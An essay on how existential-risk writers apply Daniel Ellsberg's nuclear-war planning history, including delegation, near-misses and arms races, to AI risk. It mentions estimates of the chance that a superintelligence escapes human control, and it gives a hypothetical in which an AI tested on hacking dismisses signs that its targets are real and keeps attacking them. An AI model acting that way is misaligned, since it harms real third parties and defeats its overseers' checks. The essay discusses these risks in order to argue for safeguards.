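# How existential-risk writers apply Daniel Ellsberg's nuclear history to AI

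## What Ellsberg saw, and who draws on it

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American economist who helped plan nuclear war for the United States government in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and spent the second half of his life campaigning against it. Most people know him for the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he gave to newspapers in 1971. He published his full account of the nuclear system in 2017 as *The Doomsday Machine: Confessions of a Nuclear War Planner*.

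Some writers on existential risk now read that account for possible lessons about artificial intelligence (AI). Ord (2020) defines an existential risk in *The Precipice* as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Examples are extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Writers who count AI as an existential risk are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Ellsberg said next to nothing about either, and most of the lessons attributed to him in debates about AI are other people's inferences from his book about nuclear weapons.

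### From RAND to the Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg studied economics at Harvard, served as an officer in the Marines, and in 1958 went to work at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. His academic research was on decision-making under uncertainty. He found that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, in a pattern inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice, which economists still call the "Ellsberg paradox". At RAND he worked on nuclear command and control, which meant studying who can order a launch, how the order is sent, and what happens when it fails to arrive.

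That work took him to the Pacific, where he interviewed commanders in the field. He found that President Eisenhower had authorized senior commanders to launch nuclear weapons when they could not reach Washington, and that some of them had passed this authority further down. He also found that the United States had no plan for fighting a general nuclear war against the Soviet Union without also striking China. Planners in the Pacific worked around the clock each year to produce a single plan and had no capacity to produce a second.

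Under President Kennedy, Ellsberg, still a consultant, drafted new guidance for the general war plan. In 1964 he joined the Pentagon to work on Vietnam, and he later spent two years in South Vietnam. He came to think that officials were lying to the public about a war that few of them expected to win. In October 1969 he began to photocopy a 7,000-page internal history of the war, which he had helped to write. He took it to Congress first, without success, and then to the press. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law against spying, and he faced up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct, as Kingsbury (2023) recounts in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*. The misconduct included a break-in by government agents at the office of Ellsberg's psychoanalyst to look for blackmail material.

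Along with the Vietnam history, Ellsberg had copied a second set of papers, on nuclear planning. He held these back because he feared they would draw attention away from the Vietnam material, and he meant to release them later. The person he trusted with them hid them among refuse, and flooding from a storm just short of hurricane strength made them impossible to recover. Ellsberg never made the leak he thought more important, and his 2017 book had to take its place.

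Ellsberg wrote his book half a century after the events, without the papers, but readers can trust it more than they might fear because the government has since declassified much of the material. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, a long interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Ellsberg pointed out that documents on delegation had been coming out since the 1990s, and that the journalist Eric Schlosser had covered the subject before him. For private conversations and Ellsberg's own reactions, readers mostly have to rely on his word.

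Seventeen publishers turned the book down, saying they could not sell the subject, before Bloomsbury took it. Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that it had sold a little over 40,000 copies in about six months. He found that respectable but well short of the change in public discussion he wanted.

### The casualty graph

In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plan for general war. He did not expect them to have an answer, but they sent back a graph almost at once. It showed about 275 million deaths at the start, rising to about 325 million over six months as injuries and fallout took effect.

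A follow-up question covered the rest of the world. The Chiefs had figures for that as well, and together the parts look like this:

| Where people would die | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China, at once | 275 |
| Soviet Union and China, over the next six months | 50 |
| Soviet allies in eastern Europe | about 100 |
| US allies in western Europe, from fallout | up to 100 |
| Neutral and other neighbouring countries, from fallout | about 100 |

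The rows add up to 625 million deaths, which Ellsberg gives as roughly 600 million. The world's population was then about three billion. The figures for allies and neutrals are uncertain because they depended on the wind. None of the rows includes possible deaths from Soviet retaliation.

Retellings tend to combine the answers. Ellsberg's son Michael, who helped edit his father's books, told the story to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)* (November 2025). He described a single graph rising from 300 million to 600 million over several months of fallout. The total is right, but the actual graph covered two countries and stopped at 325 million, and the rest came from the second answer.

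In the book, Ellsberg recalls thinking that "this piece of paper should not exist". One reason was the size of the number, and another was surely how quickly it came. He had supposed that the planners had never worked out what their plan would do, but they had, and they kept the plan anyway.

Ellsberg stayed and tried to make the plan less bad, which matters for the later comparisons with AI. By Michael's account, his revised guidance would have reduced the death toll to about 100 million by the planners' own estimates. Ellsberg saw this as an improvement at the time, but later called his part in the process the most shameful thing he ever did.

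### Why he called it a doomsday machine

In 1961 nobody accounted for the smoke from a nuclear war. In the 1980s scientists proposed that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and that the darkened sky would ruin harvests around the world, an effect called nuclear winter. Ellsberg treated this as settled and concluded that the superpowers had built what the title of his book calls *The Doomsday Machine*. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet "doomsday machine" automatically destroys life on earth once a bomb falls on Russia. Ellsberg, who left the cinema thinking he had more or less watched a documentary, uses the name for the real American and Soviet (now Russian) arsenals and the systems that launch them.

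Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that a few hundred nuclear weapons on cities would cut sunlight by about 70 per cent. He said the world holds roughly 60 days of food, so nearly everyone would starve. Perhaps one person in a hundred would survive, mostly in places such as Australia and New Zealand.

That is probably too confident. When Wiblin told him that some well-informed people doubted the theory of nuclear winter, Ellsberg answered that he was no scientist and had to choose whom to rely on. He relied on Alan Robock and Brian Toon, two climate researchers who had modelled the effects. He acknowledged that a new paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed their results for a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, but objected that it used a classified model which outsiders could not check. He also said a government scientist he trusted believed that the cooling would follow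 if enough smoke rose high enough, but that how much would do so was still uncertain. Ord, who takes nuclear winter seriously, thinks it "far from certain" that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity or civilisation, and warns against treating the chance of such a war as the chance of that outcome.

The gap matters under Ord's definition because a war that killed billions of people but left survivors who rebuilt would not be an existential catastrophe, even though it would be the worst event in history. Ellsberg's one per cent who survive would still number about 70 million, and he does not settle in his book whether they could recover.

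Ellsberg wanted the United States to scrap its land-based intercontinental missiles, which a president must launch on warning or risk losing, to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and to cut its arsenal to about 100 warheads on submarines. He did not want it to give up all its nuclear weapons while Russia kept some. He thought China's small arsenal, as it stood in 2018, was close to a sane policy.

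### What he said about AI

Ellsberg mentioned artificial intelligence twice in the 2018 interview, which ran for more than two hours. In one mention, an aside, he discussed AI only as a means of delivering a nuclear weapon. He was arguing that North Korea could destroy an American city without a missile, because it could send a bomb by boat, and AI could steer the boat without a crew.

The other mention came near the end and is potentially more useful to AI writers. Ellsberg had been talking about Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, whom he admired more than anyone else in the last century. Gorbachev had let a huge secret biological weapons programme continue because, by Ellsberg's account, the military threatened to overthrow him if he stopped it. If a man like that could do that, Ellsberg said, it was hard to be confident that humans would survive. He then listed nuclear weapons, climate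 change, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and biological warfare, and said that anyone confident of surviving them all was ignorant or "crazy". He thought survival very unlikely, though not impossible.

By 2018, Ellsberg's list of dangers included AI, but he did not explain how it might do harm. He was pessimistic because of what people in power will go along with to keep their position. That argument applies to any dangerous technology controlled by a government or a company, so it gives no reason to think AI is more or less dangerous than the other items on his list.

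Ellsberg had little to add later. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and shortly after doctors told Ellsberg he had terminal cancer, Kingsbury asked him what scared him. Ellsberg named nuclear war and the climate. He died that June (Solomon 2023, *Daniel Ellsberg Wanted Americans to See the Truth About War*).

The fullest evidence comes from Michael, who had begun to worry about AI early in 2023 and raised it with his father. He told Shapira that Daniel did not dismiss the subject but was agnostic and said it was not his field. When Michael showed him one of OpenAI's GPT models, Daniel was not much impressed. This account is second-hand, and Michael himself puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent if anyone builds a superintelligence. He would have good reason to say that his father agreed with him, so his report that Daniel did not seems more credible. Michael believes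 he could have persuaded his father by now. He may be right, but he is guessing, since they never had that argument.

Bloomsbury published *Truth and Consequence*, a selection from Ellsberg's notebooks edited by Michael and by Ellsberg's longtime assistant Jan R. Thomas, on 3 March 2026, according to Kirkus Reviews. The book's description on Ellsberg's website lists the problem of evil, the massacre of innocents, the threat of nuclear war and the dangers of unquestioned obedience among its themes, and does not mention AI. Neither does *The Moral Architecture of Daniel Ellsberg in Truth and Consequence*, a review by his friend Peter Dale Scott (2026). In a 2021 note quoted in the review, Ellsberg distinguished ordinary human madness from the "extraordinary and unprecedented" kind, in which he put climate change and nuclear weapons. He had thus gone back to two items, after listing five in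 the interview three years earlier.

### Who uses him, and for what

Few writers explicitly apply Ellsberg's history to AI. The clearest case is *Are you really in a race?* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk. It pairs Ellsberg with the physicist Leo Szilárd, who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Both men mistakenly believed that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, in Ellsberg's case because of the supposed missile gap. Belfield wants people who think they are in a race to build AGI to first check that the race is real. He then wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with a reader who had criticised the post. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* extends the warning to "critical technologies" in general.

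In his conversation with Michael Ellsberg, Shapira likens the heads of AI companies to the war planners of 1961 because he sees both as managing a trade-off that nobody should have accepted. Michael focuses on insiders in secret programmes or AI companies who know what the public does not, and he takes the Pentagon Papers as their model. Shapira also sees "a little bit" of Daniel Ellsberg's heroism in Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing an agreement that would have restricted what he could say.

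Daniel Ellsberg himself believed in a duty to speak out, and by 2018 he had already extended it from governments to tobacco and oil companies, so applying it to an AI company is only a small extension. It is his son Michael who believes that AI may kill everyone.

A larger group of writers uses Ellsberg, or the history he tells, to think about nuclear war or existential risk in general. The 2018 interview is one example, even though 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced it, also works on AI. Wiblin learned from the book that governments can keep secrets for decades, that armed services mislead their civilian superiors, and that groups become brutal gradually without anyone deciding on it. He applied none of these lessons to AI. Reviewers on the Effective Altruism Forum have likewise treated the book as being about nuclear weapons and how hard it is to build institutions that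 do not fail.

Ord is the most borderline case. *The Precipice* opens with an episode that Ellsberg also tells, in which a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo in October 1962. The main text tells it without naming Ellsberg. More than twenty pages later, Ord turns to AI and argues separately that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and that a machine that surpassed those abilities could take over that position. He says the new threats will resemble nuclear weapons in that they will come from sudden breakthroughs and the actions of a few, but he does not say what people who build or govern AI should learn from the submarine episode.

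## Near-misses and institutions that make catastrophe possible

Ellsberg believed that nuclear war could begin without any leader wanting it. The arrangements he studied for RAND would have let a frightened officer in the Pacific start one, and most of them existed for reasons that sounded sensible.

### From a bomb on Washington to an officer in the Pacific

Planners feared a "decapitating" attack, in which a single bomb on Washington would kill the president and everyone entitled to take over. If only the president could order a launch, that bomb would leave the country unable to retaliate, which would give an enemy a reason to drop it. Eisenhower therefore gave his commanders authority to launch. They feared the same kind of attack on their own headquarters, so they delegated that authority further. Ellsberg could not establish whether the president knew they had done so.

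Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that before satellites, Washington's link to the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day, and that lower commanders also lost contact daily. An officer whose radio went dead during a crisis could not easily tell whether reception was bad or Washington had been destroyed, and he had authority to act on the assumption that it had been destroyed.

If he guessed wrong, he could carry out only the single plan, which struck China whatever China had done. When Ellsberg asked the admirals about leaving China out, they were indignant. Their forces could reach few Soviet targets, so they would have had little part in a war against the Soviet Union alone. The planners had also provided no way to recall the bombers after an order to attack, presumably because an enemy might steal the recall code. Each plane carried an envelope containing the code that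 authenticated such an order, and the code was the same in every plane, so a pilot who realized this could have sent all the planes at his base to attack.

The planners put much effort into the wrong details. They scheduled explosions to the second so that no bomber would fly into the blast from another's bomb, but the schedule assumed that every plane took off on time and ignored the weather. When Ellsberg raised this with a planner, the man said he had thought of it too. He first defended the work as a way to save pilots' lives, and when Ellsberg pointed out that it could not do that, he said those were his orders.

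A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum finds ordinary motives at each step in Ellsberg's book, and nobody in this account sets out to make an accidental war more likely. The services wanted larger budgets, and Congress set budgets using the services' own intelligence, so the services overestimated the enemy (the missile gap is the best-known result). They also competed, so each insisted on a part in the war, and hundreds of bombs ended up aimed at Moscow from all sides. Air Force planners wanted no delay and little extra work, which led to the shared codes. The reviewer also notes that when Ellsberg described a possible catastrophe to an official, the official tended to agree that it could happen, but nothing changed.

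Because the United States kept delegation secret, it could not deter a strike on Washington, a benefit that might have justified the danger. The Soviet Union later made the same mistake by keeping Dead Hand secret, a system for launching its remaining missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

Some of this is out of date. Satellites fixed the daily loss of contact, although Ellsberg pointed out that both sides were working on weapons to destroy satellites, so the links might fail just when a war began. He believed that some delegation remained in force, but his direct knowledge of the plans stopped around 1970, and he relied on other people for information about the present system.

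### The submarine B-59

*The Precipice* opens with an episode that shows a similar chain on the Soviet side. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship found the submarine B-59 and dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had been out of radio contact for days and did not know whether war had begun. The ventilation had broken, the temperature was 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, and men were passing out from carbon dioxide. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed.

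Ord writes that on any of the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two men would have been enough. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also necessary. Arkhipov refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface.

In his endnotes, Ord credits *The Doomsday Machine* for the paragraph about the three consents and Arkhipov's refusal. His source for Savitsky's furious order is a 2012 work by Thomas Blanton, William Burr and Svetlana Savranskaya. The view that a nuclear strike would have brought a nuclear reply is that of Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense at the time. Ord also thanks Ellsberg and dozens of other experts for their advice.

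The account of Savitsky's words relies on the memory of one officer on board, Vadim Orlov, who told the story some forty years later. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing, and Ord acknowledges that he might not have gone through with it.

Ord's case also rests on the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba. There were 158 warheads, more than 90 of them short-range weapons for use against an invasion, and the Americans did not know about the short-range ones. Khrushchev had let the local commander decide whether to fire these. He withdrew that permission after Kennedy's television address, but feared that his officers would disobey him. He had reason to, since a Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against his explicit orders. The United States had come close to invading, on the assumption that the Soviets would not respond with nuclear weapons.

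Kennedy later put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". His adviser Paul Nitze put it at 10 per cent. Ord thinks these figures were somewhat too high given what the Americans knew at the time, but about right given what historians have since learned. His own estimate is 10 to 50 per cent.

He concludes that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that luck will not hold forever. The Cuban evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that leaders had far less control over their own forces than they believed. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both cautious and wanted to avoid war, but more wisdom at the top would have done little to restrain a submarine with no radio contact. Ellsberg found something very similar in the Pacific, and this is probably the more useful lesson for anyone designing an institution.

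### Whether the first bomb would ignite the air

Ellsberg and Ord also go back to 1945, when scientists made a decision for everyone alive. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, which would heat more air, and if the air gained energy faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet.

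The calculation therefore compares the energy the air gains with the energy it loses. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, estimated that the Trinity test explosion would be nowhere near hot enough to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react, so the physicists could not strictly rule ignition out, according to Physics Today. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in 1946, a year after the test. They found that the air always loses energy faster than it gains it. Even at the worst point, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and reaching that point would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned.

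The physics did not reassure Ellsberg. In his account, Enrico Fermi, whom he calls the best experimental physicist in the world, put the chance that the calculations had missed some important effect at 10 per cent. Ellsberg treats this as a 10 per cent chance of destroying all life, but the two are different. If a sound calculation rules out ignition, the remaining risk is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance that the mistake hides an ignition. If the first is 10 per cent and the second is one in a thousand, the risk is one in ten thousand, which is still far too high for a gamble with everyone's life, but a thousand times lower than Ellsberg's figure. Fermi was also offering bets that day on whether the bomb would burn up New Mexico or the whole world. It is hard to know how seriously he meant the second bet, since nobody would have survived to collect on it.

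Ord likewise worries mainly about errors in the model, and counts the episode among cases where experts were careless about a small chance of catastrophe. The best evidence for this worry came nine years later, with the 1954 test of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. Its designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, but it reacted, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. An error of that size in the energy gains would have eliminated the 1.6 margin in the ignition calculation, though only at temperatures that no bomb of the time could produce. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with the Castle Bravo accident.

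Bethe wrote in 1976 that atmospheric ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but Ellsberg's complaint about who made the decision still partly holds. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, so the project could have waited for better measurements. As far as Ellsberg could find, nobody told President Truman that there was any question of ignition.

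### Calculating the risk from AI

AI writers have picked up the ignition story more readily than any other part of this history. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, wants companies to work out a "Compton constant" before they release a superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, uses the term for the probability that such a system escapes human control. Tegmark puts it at 90 per cent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules.

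The name comes from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, who is supposed to have approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. This account is doubtful. It goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and in the passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton says he would have stopped if the chances had come out at more than about three in one million. That is the highest risk he would accept, nine times the one-in-three-million figure in The Guardian, and he does not give the calculated odds there.

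A larger problem with the comparison is that nobody has equations for whether an AI will escape control. The bomb physicists had equations for energy gained and lost, and mainly doubted the inputs. A company could publish a Compton constant of 1 per cent or 90 per cent, and outsiders would have no way to check it. The demand may still be useful, because a company that publishes a number has to defend it, but the number would deserve much less confidence than Bethe's.

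Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the Trinity test to ask who may take such a risk. He calls it the one striking predecessor of the choice AI companies now face. The 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He says both projects went ahead anyway. The parallel is weaker for Trinity, because the 1946 report's call for further work came after the test.

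Häggström's argument about repetition is better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Häggström replies that nobody should apply such a limit to each release separately, because the risks add up. At 2 per cent per release, the total chance of extinction passes one half at the thirty-fifth release. The physicists had to be right about only one explosion, but AI companies release new models every few months.

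Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, rather than a veto for every person, which would end most large engineering projects. Such elections would be hard to achieve, but they would answer Ellsberg's objection that a few people gambled with everyone's lives and told nobody.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) also looked to this history for insights that might help scientists working on AI.

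### How many fingers are on the button

Michael Ellsberg applies his father's discovery about delegation to AI by asking how many fingers are on the button. There turned out to be many more than one for nuclear weapons. The button itself is harder to identify for AI, since it could be the decision to train a more powerful model, to release it, or to let it act on its own. Letting a model act on its own is closest to delegation, because people give it authority to decide in situations where they will not be present.

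A hypothetical case, which neither Ellsberg nor Ord discusses, fits the pattern. Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model that everything it can reach is a simulation, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. The model finds signs that its targets are real companies, discounts them and continues the task.

B-59's crew wrongly feared that a war had started, and this model would wrongly take real companies for part of an exercise. In both cases, a false picture of the world is combined with the means to act on it. On the submarine, a third person had to agree before the crew could launch its nuclear torpedo, and he did not. In the test, nothing would stop the model unless the testers had built in a similar check. Such a break-in would do far less harm than a nuclear attack, so it would be a near-miss only in a weak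 sense. The example illustrates how an AI could do damage by acting on a mistaken premise, but it is not evidence that an AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether near-misses are bad news

A sceptic can read these stories as signs that the system may be sturdier than Ellsberg thought, since somebody noticed that the alarms were false and no war followed. The checks worked in a frightening case in 1979, when Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was about to phone at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack and learned that the alarm was false.

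Arithmetic partly supports the sceptic. If ten events had each carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 2 per cent, so most of them were probably much less dangerous than Cuba. A partial reply is that survival is weak evidence that the risk was low, since few people would be around to study the record after a war that killed nearly everyone.

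Looking at what stopped each event is more useful. A filter that catches a false alarm will probably catch the next one like it. But Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, was on B-59 by chance, so we can infer little from his presence about the other three submarines. It also matters whether anyone repairs the fault afterwards, and the officials in Ellsberg's account agreed with him but changed nothing.

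Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace. Ellsberg partly agreed. He told Wiblin and Harris that West Berlin, surrounded by Soviet divisions, stayed out of Soviet hands only because the United States might have blown up the world over it, but he objected to taking that risk.

Another reviewer of his book on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to work out that price. Suppose nuclear weapons prevented a conventional war on the scale of the Second World War, with 50 to 100 million deaths, at the cost of one Cuban crisis. A nuclear war at that time might have killed 500 to 1,000 million people. Multiplying by the chance of war gives the expected deaths:

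| Chance of nuclear war | If it kills 500 million | If it kills 1,000 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (Nitze) | 50 million | 100 million |
| One in three (Kennedy's lower figure) | 167 million | 333 million |
| Even (Kennedy's higher figure) | 250 million | 500 million |

With Kennedy's odds, the expected deaths from deterrence exceed the deaths it prevented, and with Nitze's odds the two are equal. The calculation makes deterrence look better by assuming that the conventional war was certain to happen without nuclear weapons, but makes it look worse by assuming that they prevented only one such war. It counts only deaths and leaves out every nuclear crisis except Cuba.

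Whether deterrence would reduce expected deaths today depends on the risk of nuclear winter. Arsenals are much smaller now, and the reviewer cites an estimate averaging about 50 million direct deaths from a nuclear war. At one-in-three odds of such a war, that is 17 million expected deaths, fewer than in the conventional war. But each 1 per cent chance that a nuclear war would starve half of humanity adds about 40 million deaths to that war's expected toll. At the same one-in-three odds, a 2.5 to 6 per cent chance of such a famine would again make expected deaths higher under deterrence than in the conventional war.

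The reviewer, who otherwise admires the book, thinks Ellsberg overstated the science here. The oil wells that burned in Kuwait in 1991 did not cool the planet, although some early models had suggested they might. Researchers later replied that a burning city would lift its smoke much higher than scattered oil fires, but critics doubt that modern cities would burn in the way this would require. The reviewer finds billions of deaths plausible if the more severe models are roughly right, but sees no consensus that they are.

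Ellsberg answered that the uncertainty is partly a choice. The Defense Department knows which targets it would hit, with what weapons, and at what height they would detonate, while outside scientists do not. He wanted Congress to fund a study using that information. He thought the study would cost very little, and said neither party had been willing to ask for one.

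## Races against an opponent who is not racing

When Ellsberg came to RAND in the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1961 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. In 1961 American analysts found that it had four. Belfield bases his warning about AI on this mistake and on an earlier one about a German atomic bomb.

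### The missile gap

The fear was based on real events. The Soviets successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American missiles failed tests in June and December. In the Gaither Report that November, a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower of a missile gap.

Missile numbers mattered because the United States relied on bombers at known airfields to retaliate. A few hundred Soviet missiles could have destroyed most of them on the ground. The Soviet Union could then have attacked, or threatened to attack until it got what it wanted.

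The four Soviet missiles that analysts found in 1961 were unprotected, ran on liquid fuel and all stood at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". *Are you really in a race?* quotes Ellsberg's argument that the Soviets could have built many more missiles, and that 1959 to 1962 was their only chance to get far enough ahead to disarm the United States. Because they had let that chance pass, he concluded, it was hard to keep believing that they wanted to conquer the world as Hitler had.

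Even correcting the mistake may have done harm. In October 1961 Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech, influenced by Ellsberg, to let the Soviets know that Washington had seen through their bluff. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield thinks the speech may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

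### Belfield's argument

The Manhattan Project began in a similar way. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret until 1939. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, so that year he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American project. Roosevelt approved serious work in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a project of its own, mainly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and the war industries needed the workers and materials. The American project went on to cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, the level Belfield uses to define a "sprint".

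He adds two more cases, one of them with the Soviet Union as the mistaken side:

| What one side feared | What it did | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | The US ran the Manhattan Project | Germany decided against a sprint in 1942 |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers in the mid-1950s | The US built up a fleet of over 2,500 bombers | The Soviets built only 93 of their M-4 bombers, which could not reach the continental US |
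| Hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by 1961 | The US rushed to build its own | The Soviets had four |
| A hidden American biological weapons programme in the 1970s | The Soviets ran the largest such programme in history | President Nixon had ended the American one |

Belfield estimates that these sprints brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the build-up of ICBMs by about five years. He suggests that the world might have had a better chance of controlling the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. These are guesses, and the missile estimate looks weaker. By his own timeline, the United States was already testing an ICBM five months before the Gaither Report, so the scare can only have enlarged and sped up an existing programme.

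He worries that well-meaning people who work on AI safety will come to believe in an "AGI gap". They would think that an opponent, most likely China, has a better than 10 per cent chance of building AGI first, and they would call for an American sprint. If the opponent is not sprinting, the American sprint will mainly make a dangerous technology arrive sooner, before anyone has made it safe.

Belfield draws three lessons: people should make sure they are really in a race, be careful when someone stresses secrecy, and not give up their power as experts too easily. On the first, he suggests that outsiders might detect a real sprint if leading researchers stopped publishing, large amounts of computing power appeared in new places, or government spending jumped. Spies and open sources could provide further evidence.

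### Why RAND felt familiar

Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, reading secret studies until late at night. The building stayed lit around the clock for people who kept their own hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. He and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, turned down a generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. When his former Harvard adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg answered that he would gladly do the work unpaid.

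Ellsberg also loved the arguments. At an early meeting he attended to take notes, he offered an opinion, and the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong". Ellsberg felt a warm glow and thought he had found a home.

Belfield recognised all this from the people around him who work on AI risk. He had heard them make the same remarks about pensions and working for nothing. They had the same blunt debates, the same shortage of women, and the same sense that they knew about a danger generals and politicians had missed.

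The resemblance is not evidence that worries about AI are mistaken, since people facing a real emergency would also work late. But RAND's history shows that blunt debate is a poor safeguard when everyone starts from the same bad numbers. Its analysts harshly criticized each other's reasoning while relying on classified intelligence estimates that outside critics could not examine.

### The scientist who left

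Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He had as much reason as anyone to fear a German bomb. The Independent recounts that he had left his wife behind in Poland and that she died in the Holocaust. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls seeing from the beginning that his reason for being at Los Alamos was weak, but he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on a bomb long before, and he resigned.

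American officials nearly stopped Joseph Rotblat from leaving the Manhattan Project and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's record of an interview with him. In a 1985 article, he recalled that they had a thick file that made him out to be a spy. The article is quoted in *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. He may have had a second motive for leaving, since he had heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

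One reader of Belfield's post pointed out that Rotblat acted on information that the other scientists at Los Alamos could have had too. Many of them had joined to beat Germany to the bomb, and almost all stayed after Germany was no longer a competitor. Belfield agreed that a sprint is probably harder to stop than to prevent. The United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either. Anyone who joins an AI project because of a rival could decide in advance what news about that rival would make them leave.

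### What the critics said

The reader who later became Belfield's co-author thought the post suffered from hindsight. This reader argued that nobody in 1942 could rule out a Nazi bomb, which would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the project. Belfield largely conceded this. He had already written that the scientists were arguably right to start, and he now called the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible. But he maintained that better information would have been valuable and that the build-up went on after the information arrived. Another reader asked whether it was then fair to call Einstein's letter a tragedy, when the tragic part was carrying on afterwards.

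A hypothetical example shows how much the objection matters for AI. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. A sprint would remove that chance, but hurried safety work would add five percentage points to the risk of extinction. The sprint is worth it only if the rival's victory would be more than half as bad as extinction. If better intelligence about the rival lowers the 10 per cent estimate to 2 per cent, the sprint is a mistake even if the two outcomes are equally bad. Acting on a small chance of disaster makes sense when acting is fairly safe, and few people who worry about AGI think a sprint would be.

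A different critic objected that two cases picked because they ended in error cannot show that people usually err in this direction. Belfield himself mentions an opposite error in his post: American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years. He conceded that he had not shown an overall pattern. He wanted to give machine-learning researchers a story they would remember when someone told them they were in a race. He suspects that overestimates are more common, because armed services and their suppliers get more money when the enemy looks strong, but he said someone would have to study it.

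A reader questioned the lesson about power, saying that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he was thinking of experts who join a race because they believe it will happen anyway, and of those who stay after losing their influence. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb, but the government overruled them and they kept working on the programme. Belfield thinks threatening to leave would have given them some leverage. It might have, although such a threat is weaker when a government can find replacements.

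### From a forum post to a Manhattan Project for AI

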